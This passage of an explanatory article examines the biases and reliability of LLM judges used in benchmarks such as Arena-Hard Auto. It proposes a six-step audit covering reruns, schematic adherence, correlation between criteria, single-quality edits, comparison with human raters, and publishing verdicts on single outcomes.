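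The adjustment can also miss bias. If a judge's length bias affects the verdict through the criterion scores, R² can stay close to 1, which puts the measured sensitivity close to zero. The method would then barely change the scores of a badly biased judge, while it would heavily shrink those of a good judge that adapts its weights to the task.

The measurement step is more useful than the adjustment. A benchmark could leave its scores unadjusted and report how far they move when someone reformats the answers. Readers could then compare that movement with the gap between two models' scores.

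### An audit that a benchmark designer could run

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. It recommends repeated runs, chance-corrected comparison with human experts, a separate evaluator for each criterion, and at least two different models, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). These checks are sensible, but Han and Kim's experiment shows that agreement between models is weak evidence of validity. The guidance, as reported, also doesn't include a check on whether an overall verdict follows from the criterion scores.

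A fuller audit of a benchmark such as Arena-Hard Auto would have six steps. The computing needn't be expensive. Han and Kim paid $237 for 129,770 judge requests, although a judge that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

1. **Run each setup at least twice, with nothing changed.** This gives the test–retest disagreement, which the designer needs to subtract from the effect of any later change. The designer should also count missing labels for the overall verdict and for each criterion. Modern output formats can nearly eliminate them: only 27 of Han and Kim's requests stayed unreadable after a retry.

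2. **Measure schematic adherence on held-out prompts, separately for each type.** With ten models, version 2.0 of Arena-Hard Auto would supply about 2,500 comparisons each for coding, mathematics and creative writing, enough to fit the polynomial model without much overfitting. A much higher R² within types than in the pooled data would point to weights that change with the task. If R² stays low although the verdicts repeat well, the formula may be too simple, or the verdicts may depend on something that the criterion scores miss. The two runs from step 1 would also show how much of the adherence comes from randomness shared within a response.

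3. **Correlate the criteria within single judgments.** The designer should do this within each model and average the results, then repeat it on a sample scored with one criterion per call. A drop in overlap beyond rerun noise would mean that joint scoring creates some of it. Whatever remains could be halo or a real relationship between the qualities, which the next step can help to separate.

4. **Edit answers to change one quality at a time.** One edit could insert a factual error without changing the style, and another could change the formatting without changing the content. People should check that each edit does only what it is meant to do. A factual error that lowers the style score reveals halo, and one that leaves the correctness score unchanged has escaped the judge. If new formatting changes the verdict but no criterion score, the verdict probably depends on something outside the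 rubric.

5. **Have several people score a sample with the same rubric.** They should give criterion scores and an overall verdict, so that the designer can calculate human schematic adherence and human overlap between criteria. This would show whether 26% unexplained variance is unusual. Each criterion needs its own comparison, because *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that total scores can smooth out differences in performance. In that study, replacing one human rater with a language model didn't lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria, which leaves 12 on which it did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends comparing the judge with each individual rater and giving more weight to answers on which people agree. On its scale, 0 is random scoring and 1 is the level of agreement between people. The human scores also provide the reference values for Zhu's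 reporting lines, and one or two hundred of them may be enough to calibrate the judge's severity.

6. **Publish single outcomes beside the aggregate score.** For each model, the benchmark could list its wins, ties and losses, the share that change on a rerun, and the share that change with a different judge. It could also mark the unstable verdicts, so that nobody uses them as training labels without checking them.
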